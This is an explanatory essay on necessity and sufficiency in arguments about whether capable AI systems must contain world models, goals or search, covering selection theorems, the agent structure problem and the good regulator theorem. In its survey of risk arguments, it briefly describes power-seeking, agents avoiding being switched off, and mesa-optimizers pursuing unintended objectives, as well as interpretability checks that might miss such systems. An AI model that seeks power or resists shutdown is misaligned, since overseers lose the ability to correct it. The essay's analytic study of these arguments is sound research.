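# Necessity and sufficiency in arguments about what advanced AI systems will contain

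## What it means to say that an AI system will contain something

In logic, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. Oxygen is necessary for a candle to burn but not sufficient, because someone also has to light the wick. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many arguments about the risks of advanced AI include a prediction about what the systems will be like inside. Researchers have argued that capable enough systems will have a model of the world, maximise a single measure of value, seek power, or pursue a goal that their developers never chose. Some of these arguments try to show that no system could do well without the feature. Others show only that a system with the feature could do well, so systems without it might do equally well.

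### An old example from control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to make machines such as aircraft, furnaces and robots behave as intended. A controller can seldom measure everything that matters. A robot's sensors may not show which floor of an office building it is on, and they sometimes register a corridor as a corner. The standard solution is to split the controller into two parts. An estimator uses the measurements so far to maintain a running estimate of the hidden facts, and a second part chooses an action based only on that estimate.

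A controller built from a separate state estimator and control rule can perform as well as any other. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and costs that grow with the square of the error, this result is called the separation principle. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the engineer can design the control rule as if the state were known, design the estimator from the sensor and noise models, and join the two. No other controller working from the same measurements does better. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) gives a more general version, which replaces the single best estimate with a full probability distribution over the possible states. Under certain technical conditions, the split still loses no performance. These results show only that one of the best controllers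 has this structure, and an equally good controller might be built quite differently.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works out two optimal controllers for a small puzzle. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. It can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. One controller keeps a *belief state*, here a probability for each door, and updates it after every sound. The other stores no probabilities and keeps listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the door on the quieter side. An agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is will make the same choices under either controller.

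The rule works because a lead of two sounds is strong evidence. Each sound multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so a lead of two gives odds of about 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Someone had to do this calculation to find the rule, but the controller that follows the rule never does it. Similarly, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes the classical results as showing that an optimal controller can use a belief state, without establishing that it has to.

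### Four claims about a feature

A claim that an AI system will contain something has to specify a class of systems, a level of performance and a feature. Once those are fixed, the four claims differ in their quantifiers ("every", "at least one" and "most").

- A feature is *necessary* for a level of performance if every system in the class that reaches the level has the feature.
- A feature is *sufficient* for a level of performance if every system in the class that has the feature reaches the level.
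- A feature is *possible* at a level of performance if at least one system that reaches the level has the feature.
- A feature is *probable* at a level of performance if most of the systems that a stated process produces, and that reach the level, have the feature.

Suppose the class is all controllers for the tiger problem, the level is optimal play, and the feature is an explicit probability for each door. The necessity claim is then false, because the counting rule plays optimally without containing those probabilities.

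The sufficiency claim is also false, because a controller could keep correct probabilities and still walk into the tiger. Textbooks call the belief state a "sufficient statistic", but this technical term means only that once the agent has its current belief, nothing else in its past would help it do better. The agent still needs a good rule for choosing actions based on that belief. The sufficiency claim becomes true if the feature is instead "keeps correct probabilities and picks the best action given them".

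The possibility claim is true, and it is what the classical theorems prove when read strictly. The probability claim cannot be judged yet, because nobody has specified the process that produces the controller. Two processes can give opposite answers for the same puzzle and the same level of play. Engineering students who had just learned about belief states would mostly hand in controllers with explicit probabilities, while an automatic search for the optimal controller with the least memory would return something like the counting rule.

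A necessity claim is the most useful kind because it covers every process that yields successful systems, including processes nobody has invented yet. It is also the easiest to refute, since a single counterexample is enough. A possibility claim needs only one example to prove it, but almost nothing follows from the claim about the next system somebody builds.

### Succeeding and being dangerous

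The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous in arguments about AI risk. The claim that building a system in a certain way is sufficient may mean that the system would succeed at its tasks or that it would be dangerous, and proving one does not settle the other.

Suppose every system that plans ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal would be both very capable and dangerous. Such planning would be sufficient for capability, but it might not be necessary, so it does not follow that very capable systems will be dangerous. Similarly, a petrol engine is enough to make a car go, and petrol can leak and catch fire, but electric cars go without petrol. The conclusion does follow if every system that is capable enough plans ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal. Without this claim of necessity, the argument shows only that one design among an unknown number is dangerous. A reader looking for the weak point in an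 argument for AI risk can usually start by checking for this claim.

### Environments, policies, goals and regret

The theorems in this area share a setting, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a convenient version of it. An *environment* has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action. A *goal* is a condition on how events unfold, such as reaching a certain state eventually, or doing several things in order. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does next, based on the goal it is given and what it has observed. The policy fully specifies the system's behaviour, but not how the system computes it.

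The running example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should find an engineer if the repair is hard and attempt the repair if engineers are scarce. Whatever it does, an observer can compare its chance of success with that of the best possible policy.

That comparison gives the measure of performance used from here on. Write V for the policy's probability of success and V* for the highest probability that any policy could achieve. The *normalised regret* is

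δ = 1 − V / V*

so that 0 is optimal and 1 is total failure. A *near-optimal* policy is one that falls short of the best achievable result by no more than a stated amount.

In a simplified version of the tiger problem, the agent listens exactly once and must then open a door. The best policy opens the door away from the sound and is safe 85 per cent of the time. Its regret is 0, even though the agent meets the tiger 15 per cent of the time, because no policy could do better after listening once. A policy that opens the door away from the sound nine times in ten, and the other door one time in ten, is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. Its regret is 1 − 0.78/0.85, or about 0.08. An agent that ignores the sound and opens a door at random is safe half the time, with a regret of about 0.41.

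Richens and colleagues require the regret bound to hold for every goal in a stated family, while Nayebi requires it to hold only on average. An agent that performs perfectly on 99 goals and fails completely on the hundredth has a worst-case regret of 1 but an average regret of 0.01. A theorem about average regret can therefore cover this agent even though a theorem that assumes a worst-case bound excludes it.

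Necessity claims need to account for regret because real systems are never optimal. Even if every optimal policy provably has some feature, a policy with regret δ = 0.05 may lack it entirely. A useful necessity claim therefore specifies a level of regret and how much of the feature a policy at that level must have.

### Training as selection

The setting so far covers all policies that could exist. Training picks out some of them, and people often think of this as selection, in which a process generates variants and those that score well become more common. Natural selection is the familiar case, but *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introductory essay, also includes a researcher who keeps some designs and scraps others, and a market that bankrupts bad traders. Its example is a builder of floor-cleaning robots. One prototype prefers polished floors until it has polished them, then prefers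 them unpolished, so it repeatedly applies and removes polish. A builder who keeps only the robots that finish the job will end up with robots that have no such loop in their preferences.

For language models the comparison with evolution is more than a figure of speech. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. They asked how the average level of some trait, such as agreeing with the user, changes after one update. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the average is then

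ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

which is the Price equation, a standard result of evolutionary biology. The second term covers changes in how much of the trait a given answer has. For a trait that anyone can read off the text it is zero, and only the covariance remains. If half of a model's answers have a trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the trait's share goes from 50 to 60 per cent.

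The reward enters the equation only through its effect on ω. In a toy model with 8,192 pairs of prompts and actions, Soubki and colleagues gave some pairs a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread when it happened to correlate with good actions and shrank when it correlated with bad ones. When no pair had the trait at the start, selection could not spread it. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding it only for being correct. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

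So selection can make a feature common even if success never required it, and can leave a useful feature rare if few of the initial variants had it. "Probable" therefore needs its own definition, one that specifies the process producing the system. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make particular traits more common. A necessity theorem, by contrast, applies to any system that performs well enough, regardless of how it was trained.

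### Three senses of "contains"

The verb "contain" still needs explaining. It raises the same kind of question as whether a taxi driver has a map of the town in her head.

In the *as-if sense*, a system has a feature if its behaviour can be described as though the feature were there. The driver takes short routes, so an observer can describe her as though she were consulting a map. This standard is easy to meet. Even a driver who turns left at every junction meets it, if the observer may suppose that her map shows every other road closed. Richens and colleagues make the same point about a policy that acts purely at random, since one can assign it beliefs and preferences that fit its behaviour even though it has learned nothing about its surroundings.

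In the *informational sense*, a system has a feature if someone could work out the feature from the system's policy. For example, someone could draw an accurate street plan by asking the driver how she would get between hundreds of pairs of places, such as the station and the hospital. The always-left driver fails this test because her answers would be the same in any town.

In the *mechanical sense*, a system has a feature if an identifiable part of its computation plays the role of that feature and the system uses it. For example, when a bridge closes, a driver who works out routes from a mental map can immediately and sensibly change every route that used it. A driver who has memorised a list of directions for each pair of places must relearn those routes one at a time. Before the closure, questioning either driver would have produced the same street plan, but only the first uses a map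 to find her way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, use a similar test. They alter what looks like an internal representation and check whether the system's behaviour changes as though the world had changed.

The three senses are easy to confuse, partly because the same word is used for all of them. Richens and colleagues avoid this confusion. Their theorem concerns a world model encoded in the policy, and they note that it does not show that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning.

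The tiger problem shows that even the mechanical sense can be ambiguous. The counting rule contains no probabilities, and on a strict reading it has no belief state. But Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the controller's current position in the count is a sufficient representation of its current belief, and anyone who knows the 85 per cent figure can convert between the two. The controller uses the count, which is an identifiable part of it. Whether the count is "a running estimate of where the tiger is" depends on how we define that phrase, and the claim that every good controller has one cannot be true or false until we do.

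### The arguments and where the question came from

Four arguments about advanced AI have this form. One is that an agent can do well at many long tasks only if it can anticipate the effects of its actions, so capable agents contain a *world model*, an approximation of how the environment changes in response to actions.

The argument from *coherence* starts from the premise that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Some theorems show that an agent that avoids such losses can be described as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. On this argument, advanced systems will be expected-utility maximisers because training and competition weed out wasteful agents.

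*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many agents will pursue them. An agent whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither can achieve its goal if somebody switches it off.

The argument about *mesa-optimization* concerns what kind of system training produces. A system that searches for options that score well on an internal objective may handle varied tasks better than one that relies on fixed habits. Training may therefore produce such a system, called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective could differ from the one the developers trained it on.

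These arguments developed separately, and the general question behind them became clear fairly late. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, or roughly, whether anything that acts as if it is pursuing a goal must have a world model, a goal and a search somewhere behind it. He did not think the question was well specified, and hoped that trying to make the answer "yes" would show what the terms ought to mean.

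In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a programme for answering questions of this kind. It aimed to prove *selection theorems*, which say what features systems will have if selection favours those that do well in a broad class of environments. These features include what sort of object a goal is, what sort of object a world model is, and how the two connect. Wentworth counted the coherence theorems as early examples but thought their assumptions fitted real agents badly. Most existing results concerned behaviour, and he also wanted results about internal structure. One reason was that researchers who want to look inside a trained network for an unwanted agent need to know what to look for. Nayebi presents his 2026 theorems as selection theorems in this tradition.

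### What hangs on the difference

The claim that an AI system might contain something can be a good reason to act. A one-day check is worth running when there is a one-in-twenty chance of a fault that would waste a hundred days. Similarly, someone can justify testing whether a particular advanced system seeks power without proving that all such systems must.

A forecast such as "advanced systems will seek power" requires either a necessity result or an argument about what actual training tends to produce. An example of a power-seeking design provides neither.

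Plans that rely on looking inside a model require the strongest claims about what it will contain. Suppose a developer plans to search each new system for an internal goal and release it if none is found. Finding a goal would be informative whatever the theory turns out to be, but finding none is reassuring only if every system capable of the dangerous behaviour has an internal goal, in the mechanical sense, and in a form the search would recognise. If dangerous systems can have such a goal but need not, the developer may be releasing one that is dangerous in some other way.

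Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help with safety, because it guarantees that an overseer can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent that meets its assumptions, and then use it to check the agent's plans. Their method only queries the policy, so the weaker, informational sense is enough. But an overseer who hoped to stop the agent from planning by deleting its world model would need to know that the model is a separate part of the agent and that the agent plans with it.

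## How to restate and test a claim of necessity

A statement such as "capable agents need a world model" leaves out most of what a claim of necessity has to specify. Six steps turn it into a claim that a reader can check.

1. Write out the class of systems, the tasks, the level of performance, the feature and the quantifier.
2. Fix the sense of "contains".
3. Check whether the proof runs from performance to the feature or from the feature to performance.
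4. Replace "optimal" with "near-optimal", and find the regret at which the conclusion lapses.
5. Try counterexamples.
6. Ask whether real systems reach the required level.

### Writing out the claim

Suppose someone claims that the maintenance robot needs a map. One full version of the claim is that any control program stores a floor plan and uses it to choose routes if it fits in the robot's memory and keeps regret to at most 0.05 when finding an engineer across all the buildings on its contract. Changing any part of this can change whether the claim is true. If the contract covers one building and the engineers always sit in the same room, the robot can follow a fixed list of turns instead of using a map.

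Whether a claim of necessity is true often depends on the choice of tasks. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of mazes without loops. A program that always follows the left-hand wall will solve every such maze, however large, without a map, so a map is not necessary for that class of mazes. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

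A claim of necessity also needs a definition of the "system". Some chess networks play well without an explicit search, but a program that uses one of these networks to compare lines of play does search. For a language model, the system might be one pass through the network, or the network together with its notes, its tools and thousands of calls.

Fixing the sense of "contains" means deciding whether the claim is about behaviour or what produces it. *Behavior versus structure*, a short explainer, uses the example of sorting programs. Bubblesort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and sorts each part. Both return the same result for the same list. Anyone can work out the ranking of the items from a correct program's output, so every correct program contains the ranking in the informational sense. But the claim that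 every correct sorting program works by swapping neighbours uses the mechanical sense, and quicksort is a counterexample.

The next step is to check which direction the proof runs. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) distinguishes the two directions. An agent with a perfect world model and unlimited computing power can act optimally by using the model to predict the result of each action and picking the best action. This argument goes from having a model to performing well. The converse, that good performance requires a model, needs a separate proof.

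The opening line of a proof usually shows which kind of claim it can support. A proof that begins "Construct a controller as follows" leads to a possibility claim, or at most a sufficiency claim. One that begins "Take any policy with regret at most δ" can lead to necessity. An equivalent way to prove necessity is to start with systems lacking the feature and show that they all fall short. Nayebi's theorem about memory takes this form. If an agent's memory cannot distinguish two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, the agent must bet badly after at least one of them.

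### Finding the regret at which the conclusion lapses

Suppose a warning light on a machine shows which of two faults it has. In 90 per cent of calls the fault is a blown fuse, and in 10 per cent it is a leak. The right repair scores 1 and the wrong repair scores 0. A robot that reads the light can always succeed, so the best possible average score, V*, is 1. Every optimal robot therefore uses the light, but a good robot need not, because one that always replaces the fuse averages 0.9.

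A robot that ignores the light and always changes the fuse succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Its regret is 0.1, so a theorem that assumes only a regret of 0.1 or less cannot show that the robot uses the light at all.

Below that level the conclusion returns gradually. Let a be the robot's chance of making the right repair when the fuse has blown, and b its chance when there is a leak. A regret of at most δ means that

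0.9a + 0.1b ≥ 1 − δ

Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 1 − 10δ.

| Regret allowed | Least success on leaks |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

At a regret of 0.05, the robot must fix at least half of the leaks. It cannot do this without using the light, because a robot that randomly treated half of all calls as leaks would also mishandle half of the blown fuses. But the theorem no longer supports the claim that the robot always acts on the light, only the weaker claim that the light changes what the robot does at least half the time.

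The threshold follows from Nayebi's formula for regret. In a choice between two actions, regret equals the chance of taking the worse one multiplied by the share of achievable success lost by taking it. If the wrong repair for a leak still worked 80 per cent of the time, ignoring the light would add only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to regret, and a robot with a regret of 0.05 could ignore it completely. A feature that matters in one task out of 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to average regret when every task is fully achievable, so average performance will almost never prove it necessary. Nayebi's theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the tests often have a clear right answer and that each of the two answers is right reasonably often.

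A worst-case bound is much more demanding. If the regret must be at most 0.05 on leaks considered separately, the robot has to fix at least 95 per cent of them.

Some results have not yet been through this step. Harwood and colleagues considered a world with n states and m actions, and the mⁿ policies that choose one fixed action for each state. Starting from complete ignorance about the world, they proved that each policy is the best one in an equal share of possible worlds, for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same everywhere. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ, which gives n log₂ m bits of information. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. Describing such a world fully takes 360 separate probabilities, so even an optimal policy contains only a small part of that information.

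They leave near-optimal policies to future work, and the number of bits could be much lower for those. Suppose a quarter of all policies in a typical world came within the allowed regret. By the same symmetry, learning that a given policy was one of them would rule out three quarters of the possible worlds, which is only 2 bits of information.

### Counterexamples to try

The standard counterexample is the *lookup table*, which pairs every possible history with an action and computes nothing else. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about giant lookup tables, uses multiplication as an example. A program can calculate the product of two numbers between 1 and 100 on request, or it can store all 10,000 answers and look up the right one. Altair points out that any policy that performs well could have a table version. If the class of systems includes programs of any size, these tables disprove every claim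 that success over a limited time requires a model, a goal or a search in the mechanical sense.

Claims in the informational sense still hold for the table, because querying it gives the same answers as querying the original agent. The theorem of Richens and colleagues therefore applies to a table just as it does to anything else that meets the theorem's assumptions.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. The same essay considers every conversation of twenty ten-word remarks that use a vocabulary of 850 words. There are 850²⁰⁰ of these, or about 10⁵⁸⁶, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) adds that a table works poorly for inputs or goals it doesn't list, since it can only interpolate naively between its entries. Both replies are good, but they narrow the claim to systems below a certain size, or systems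 that face situations nobody listed in advance, and the written-out version should include that limit.

Garrabrant gave a different reply when he raised the question in 2019. He suggested that the only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent may be to search for it with something agent-like. A program that prints every possible table would not avoid the need for such a search, because someone would still have to pick out the right table. He therefore proposed looking for the agent-like architecture in the program, its causal history, and whatever process brought it to anyone's attention.

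Training is itself a search through possible networks, so counting it as the required search may save the claim. But the claim would then be true of every trained network, and couldn't be used to work out what any of them has inside. A developer who plans to look for an internal goal in a network needs the narrower claim, about the network itself.

A second counterexample, from a reader's comment on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), is a program whose modelling and planning nobody can separate. It starts with a rough plan, samples several guesses about what the world is like, and scores each guess by how well it fits the evidence. It then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each guess, with bigger adjustments for better-fitting guesses, and repeats the process.

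Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the engineers are in the workshop and 20 per cent likely that they are in the canteen. An ordinary planner would store those figures and use them to choose a route. This program never stores them, but over many rounds the workshop guesses influence its plan four times as much as the canteen guesses, and it ends up with the same plan as the ordinary planner. The commenter argued that this works whenever modelling and planning both proceed by small adjustments of this kind, though it generally takes more computation.

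So a good system does not need to store its overall picture of the world anywhere. It may still have to make predictions, and each guess is a small, temporary model. Another reader asked whether the program was in fact modelling. The commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep the two jobs separate.

Another example from that discussion suggests that efficiency matters. A computer builds simple robots, sends them out to gather a resource, and each day makes more robots like the best performers. This process has no obvious world model or planner. To save time, the computer could train a network to predict how well a design will do, then search for designs with high predictions. It would then have an obvious model and an obvious search. An argument that leaves out limits on time and memory may therefore leave out the main reason to expect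 such structure.

The third kind of counterexample is a part that is present but unused. Anyone could take a robot that works well without a map and save a floor plan in a file that its control program never opens. The robot would then contain a map but perform exactly as before.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Researchers look for information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. To test whether the network uses the information, they can replace part of that activity with activity from another input, a method called *patching*. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied both methods to image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes could read little there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from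 those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar gap in conversations where a language model had to infer how expert its partner was. Probes could read the partner's expertise from early layers, but that information affected the model's output only past the midpoint of the network. Information can also be present in a system that fails. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model had given a wrong answer, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

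Disabling a part is a better test of necessity than a probe, but it can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once because it disturbs other regions downstream, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. Disabling a part can therefore make it look essential when it isn't. It can also make an important part look unnecessary, because language models can partly make up for disabled components.

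### The agent structure problem

Garrabrant's question is now called the *agent structure problem*, and much of the work on it has gone into stating it so that lookup tables do not immediately settle it. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof, and Wentworth then described what he would accept as a solution. The theorem's premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states. Its conclusion is that the system very probably has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as systems get larger or more strongly optimised.

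Wentworth's search process takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, and it exchanges almost nothing else with the rest of the system. It need not list every option and check each one. His world model is also a separate part with a limited interface, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. A solution also has to allow for an environment with hidden facts and a vast number of states, and be able to describe neural networks and living things. Proofs that a system merely behaves as though it had these parts get no credit.

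He set a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all of them. That makes sense for a research programme, where researchers can learn from a failed formulation and try another. But an argument about AI risk relies on a particular claim, and if that claim has a counterexample, it doesn't help that a better version might exist.

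The
 words "very probably" make this a probability claim, so a solution has to specify how the systems arise. The premise may also be too loose. One reader objected that a black hole steers far-away matter into a small set of states without having a model of anything. Others proposed a computer that automatically takes over machines through a security flaw, and were told that this works only until somebody fixes the flaw. The word "robustly", which Wentworth added after publishing the post, has to exclude cases like that.

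Altair offered a more formal version in 2024, after a few months of work with a small team. It proceeds as follows.

1. A policy and an environment take turns. The environment produces an observation, the policy updates its memory and acts, and the environment changes in response.
2. Choose a varied class of environments and a class of policies. Policies here are something like programs, so that two of them can behave alike and still differ inside.
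3. Run every policy in every environment for a fixed time, and measure how far its overall performance falls short of the ideal.
4. Discard the policies that fall short by more than a chosen amount.
5. Discard the policies whose descriptions are longer than a chosen limit.
6. Score the rest for agent structure. An ideal agent, with a world model, a planner and a representation of its values, gets the top score, and a lookup table perhaps gets zero.
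7. Find a function that takes the permitted shortfall, the length limit and the running time, and gives the least agent structure that any remaining policy can have.

A function that always gives zero would technically qualify. Altair hoped for one that approaches the top score as the running time grows and the other two quantities shrink.

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. Suppose each step brings one of two observations and calls for one of two actions. After 20 observations there are 2²⁰ possible histories, so a table needs 1,048,576 bits to store its actions for that step alone. If an agent that does the job takes a million bits to describe, a limit of a million bits allows the agent and excludes the table. Some tables have patterns that allow a shorter description, but a program that exploits those patterns is no longer a plain list, and whatever structure it has is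 worth studying.

If the limit on length is too tight, no successful policy fits within it. Altair compares this to a ten-line computer program, which can do only a few things. Any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so the theorem would "prove" both that all the successful policies are agents and that none of them is. Altair therefore sets the limit no lower than the length of some policy that is an agent. The remaining step is to show that no non-agent within that limit does equally well.

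This was a problem statement, not a theorem. Altair declined to call it a conjecture because most of its terms, including "agent structure", had no definition yet. He also acknowledged that some policies might perform perfectly without agent structure. Dovetail, the research group behind the 2024 version, calls the statement a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*.

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) makes some progress on the easier parts by calculating the size of the smallest table that could reproduce a program's behaviour on the inputs someone has tested. If the N inputs and N outputs are all different strings, the table has 2N entries and needs at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. A 10,000-bit program that gives correct answers on 502 such inputs is therefore too short to be a table. Harwood calls this a "(very weak!) selection theorem", and readers pointed out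 that real programs often mix tables with calculation. For example, a program can square the last digit of a number by extracting the digit and then looking up its square in a list of ten.

Harwood and colleagues' result on n log m bits is another advance, but they note that they make no claim about the form an internal model takes. Their result measures information, while the earlier one excludes plain tables, and neither shows that a successful system has a separate model and search.

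Dovetail argues that it would be useful to know whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, whatever the answer. If it does, people could tell how agentic a system is from its behaviour alone. If it does not, there can be reliable, capable systems that are not agents and are therefore less dangerous. But a table copied from a dangerous agent would do everything the agent does in the situations the table lists. It would be safer only in other situations, where the agent could still pursue its goal and the table could not.

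### Whether real systems reach the required level

A theorem can be correct and still apply to no existing system. A good test score is not enough to show that it applies, because regret compares a system with the best possible policy, and for most real tasks nobody knows how good that is. Suppose a robot finds an engineer on 76 per cent of calls and its best rival manages 80 per cent. Measured against the rival, its regret is 1 − 0.76/0.80 = 0.05. But if the best possible policy would succeed 95 per cent of the time, the true regret is 0.20. Comparison with rivals therefore gives only a lower limit on regret, but a necessity theorem requires an upper limit. Without further knowledge, the only upper limit comes from assuming that perfect success is possible, which here gives 0.24.

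Language models are too small to be plain tables, since the number of possible inputs far exceeds anything they could store, but they might be something in between. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, starts from the puzzle that the models of early 2026 seemed capable without being much like agents. In 2019 its author would have expected systems this capable to pursue goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control.

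The post suggests that a language model is a huge collection of small circuits that share one network and can pass results to one another. Each circuit is *shallow*, which means it takes only a limited number of steps in sequence. In GPT-3, for example, a single multiplication of large matrices takes 13 or 14 sequential steps when fully parallelised. The network has a fixed number of such operations, so one pass through it leaves limited room for a long search. On this view, the model mostly selects a suitable circuit rather than planning. As evidence, the post observes that models often try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of a failure, and that their misbehaviour looks opportunistic rather than planned.

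If this were right, a capable system could pass Altair's length limit without much agent structure. The post also guesses that developers could check and correct nearly all the circuits one at a time, which would make alignment largely a matter of using enough computing power.

Several readers accepted the post's description but rejected its conclusions. Simple circuits can be combined into almost any program, just as logic gates make up a computer, so shallow parts do not rule out deep planning by the whole. The post treats each written token as a bottleneck of about ten bits, but other readers noted that a model can also draw on its internal activity at earlier positions, which carries far more information. One critic asked what it would mean for a circuit that does addition to be "aligned". The post concedes that long written reasoning allows vastly more sequential steps, and that the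 implications have not been worked out.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the system. A model may do no general search in a single pass, yet carry one out when it writes and rereads thousands of words of reasoning. The post also relies on casual observation and a rough count of steps, with no experiment that could distinguish a collection of circuits from a planner. It identifies a possibility that the theorems don't rule out, but does not establish that language models are an example of it.

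### Signs that an audit has gone wrong

A feature so weak that everything has it is a warning sign. If "world model" means any internal state that is correlated with the outside world, then a sundial has one, because its shadow follows the sun. Trying a definition on a sundial or a thermostat is quick and often shows that the definition needs tightening. A related problem is a standard that a system can meet by doing the same thing every time. Nayebi notes this problem in the good regulator theorem, an early result in control theory.

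The premise can also contain the conclusion. Garrabrant noticed that one could define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. The claim would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about actual machines. Real theorems can be closer to this than they first appear. Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem feel unnatural, because succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling how likely each action is to lead to each state. The proof is still valid, but its relevance depends on whether ordinary work includes such goals.

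The feature in the conclusion should also be the one in the proof, since a model that someone can extract from a policy may not be a part that engineers could delete. Meanings can shift in a similar way when somebody finds a counterexample and a defender redefines "search" or "robust" to exclude it. Some of these changes are improvements, but each produces a new claim that has to be audited from the first step.

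## World models: from a helpful design to a proved requirement

Of the four arguments, the one about world models has come closest to a proof of necessity. It began as advice to engineers, who often start designing a controller for airport traffic, for example, by modelling the flights. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that no good controller can do without a model. They thought the result also applied to brains, which would have to model their surroundings to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. Their theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, and later researchers had to change both the assumptions and the meaning of "model" to get a result resembling the original claim.

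### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to control the outcome of a process. In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. They count a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the outcome's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. An entropy of zero means the same outcome occurs every time.

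Suppose a regulator opens or shuts a storeroom window depending on the weather. If it sometimes opens and sometimes shuts the window in the same weather, with different results, it could make the results more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common result. So an optimal regulator never varies its response to the same weather in a way that changes the result. It might still choose at random between two responses with the same result, but Conant and Ashby treat this as unnecessary complexity and remove it. That leaves a regulator with one fixed response to each state of the system, and they call any such regulator a model of the system.

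This standard is very low. If shutting the window always keeps the storeroom dry, a regulator that never opens it gets the same outcome whatever the weather. This regulator is optimal and has one fixed response to each state, so it counts as a model of the weather, even if it is just a window painted shut.

Entropy is also an odd choice of measure. A reader of a later post on the theorem objected that low entropy doesn't show whether the outcome is the desired one. A heating system that always kept the building at the same freezing temperature would be a perfect regulator by this measure.

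Conant and Ashby acknowledged that, even under their weak definition, some optimal regulators are not models, and described these as unnecessarily complex. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, read the theorem as showing only that at least one optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which makes it a possibility claim. Conant and Ashby also saw a danger in their own definitions, remarking that "model" has so many meanings that one could make almost any assertion true by adjusting them.

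### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) makes two main changes to the original theorem: the regulator gets an observation that may leave the system's state uncertain, and it must maximise expected utility. The original proof assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so a regulator that just copies its input to its output qualifies as a model. In Wentworth's version, if two observations imply the same probabilities for the state, the best response to one is also the best response to the other. An optimal regulator that doesn't vary its response needlessly therefore behaves as if it first works out those probabilities and then chooses a response based on them alone.

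Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same result for regulators that minimise entropy, and allows chance to affect the outcome. Wentworth had been unsure whether this would work, because the regulator can no longer treat each observation separately. Two responses can each lead to a predictable outcome, but if those outcomes differ, the mixture can still be unpredictable. Harwood points out that these results describe only how the regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, and imply nothing further about its internal structure. A good regulator may still give the same output every time.

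Wentworth's other change goes further by giving the regulator information in two batches and requiring it to store something from the first until the second arrives. If four conditions hold, the stored information must be a model.

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- It has to keep information from the first batch until it decides.
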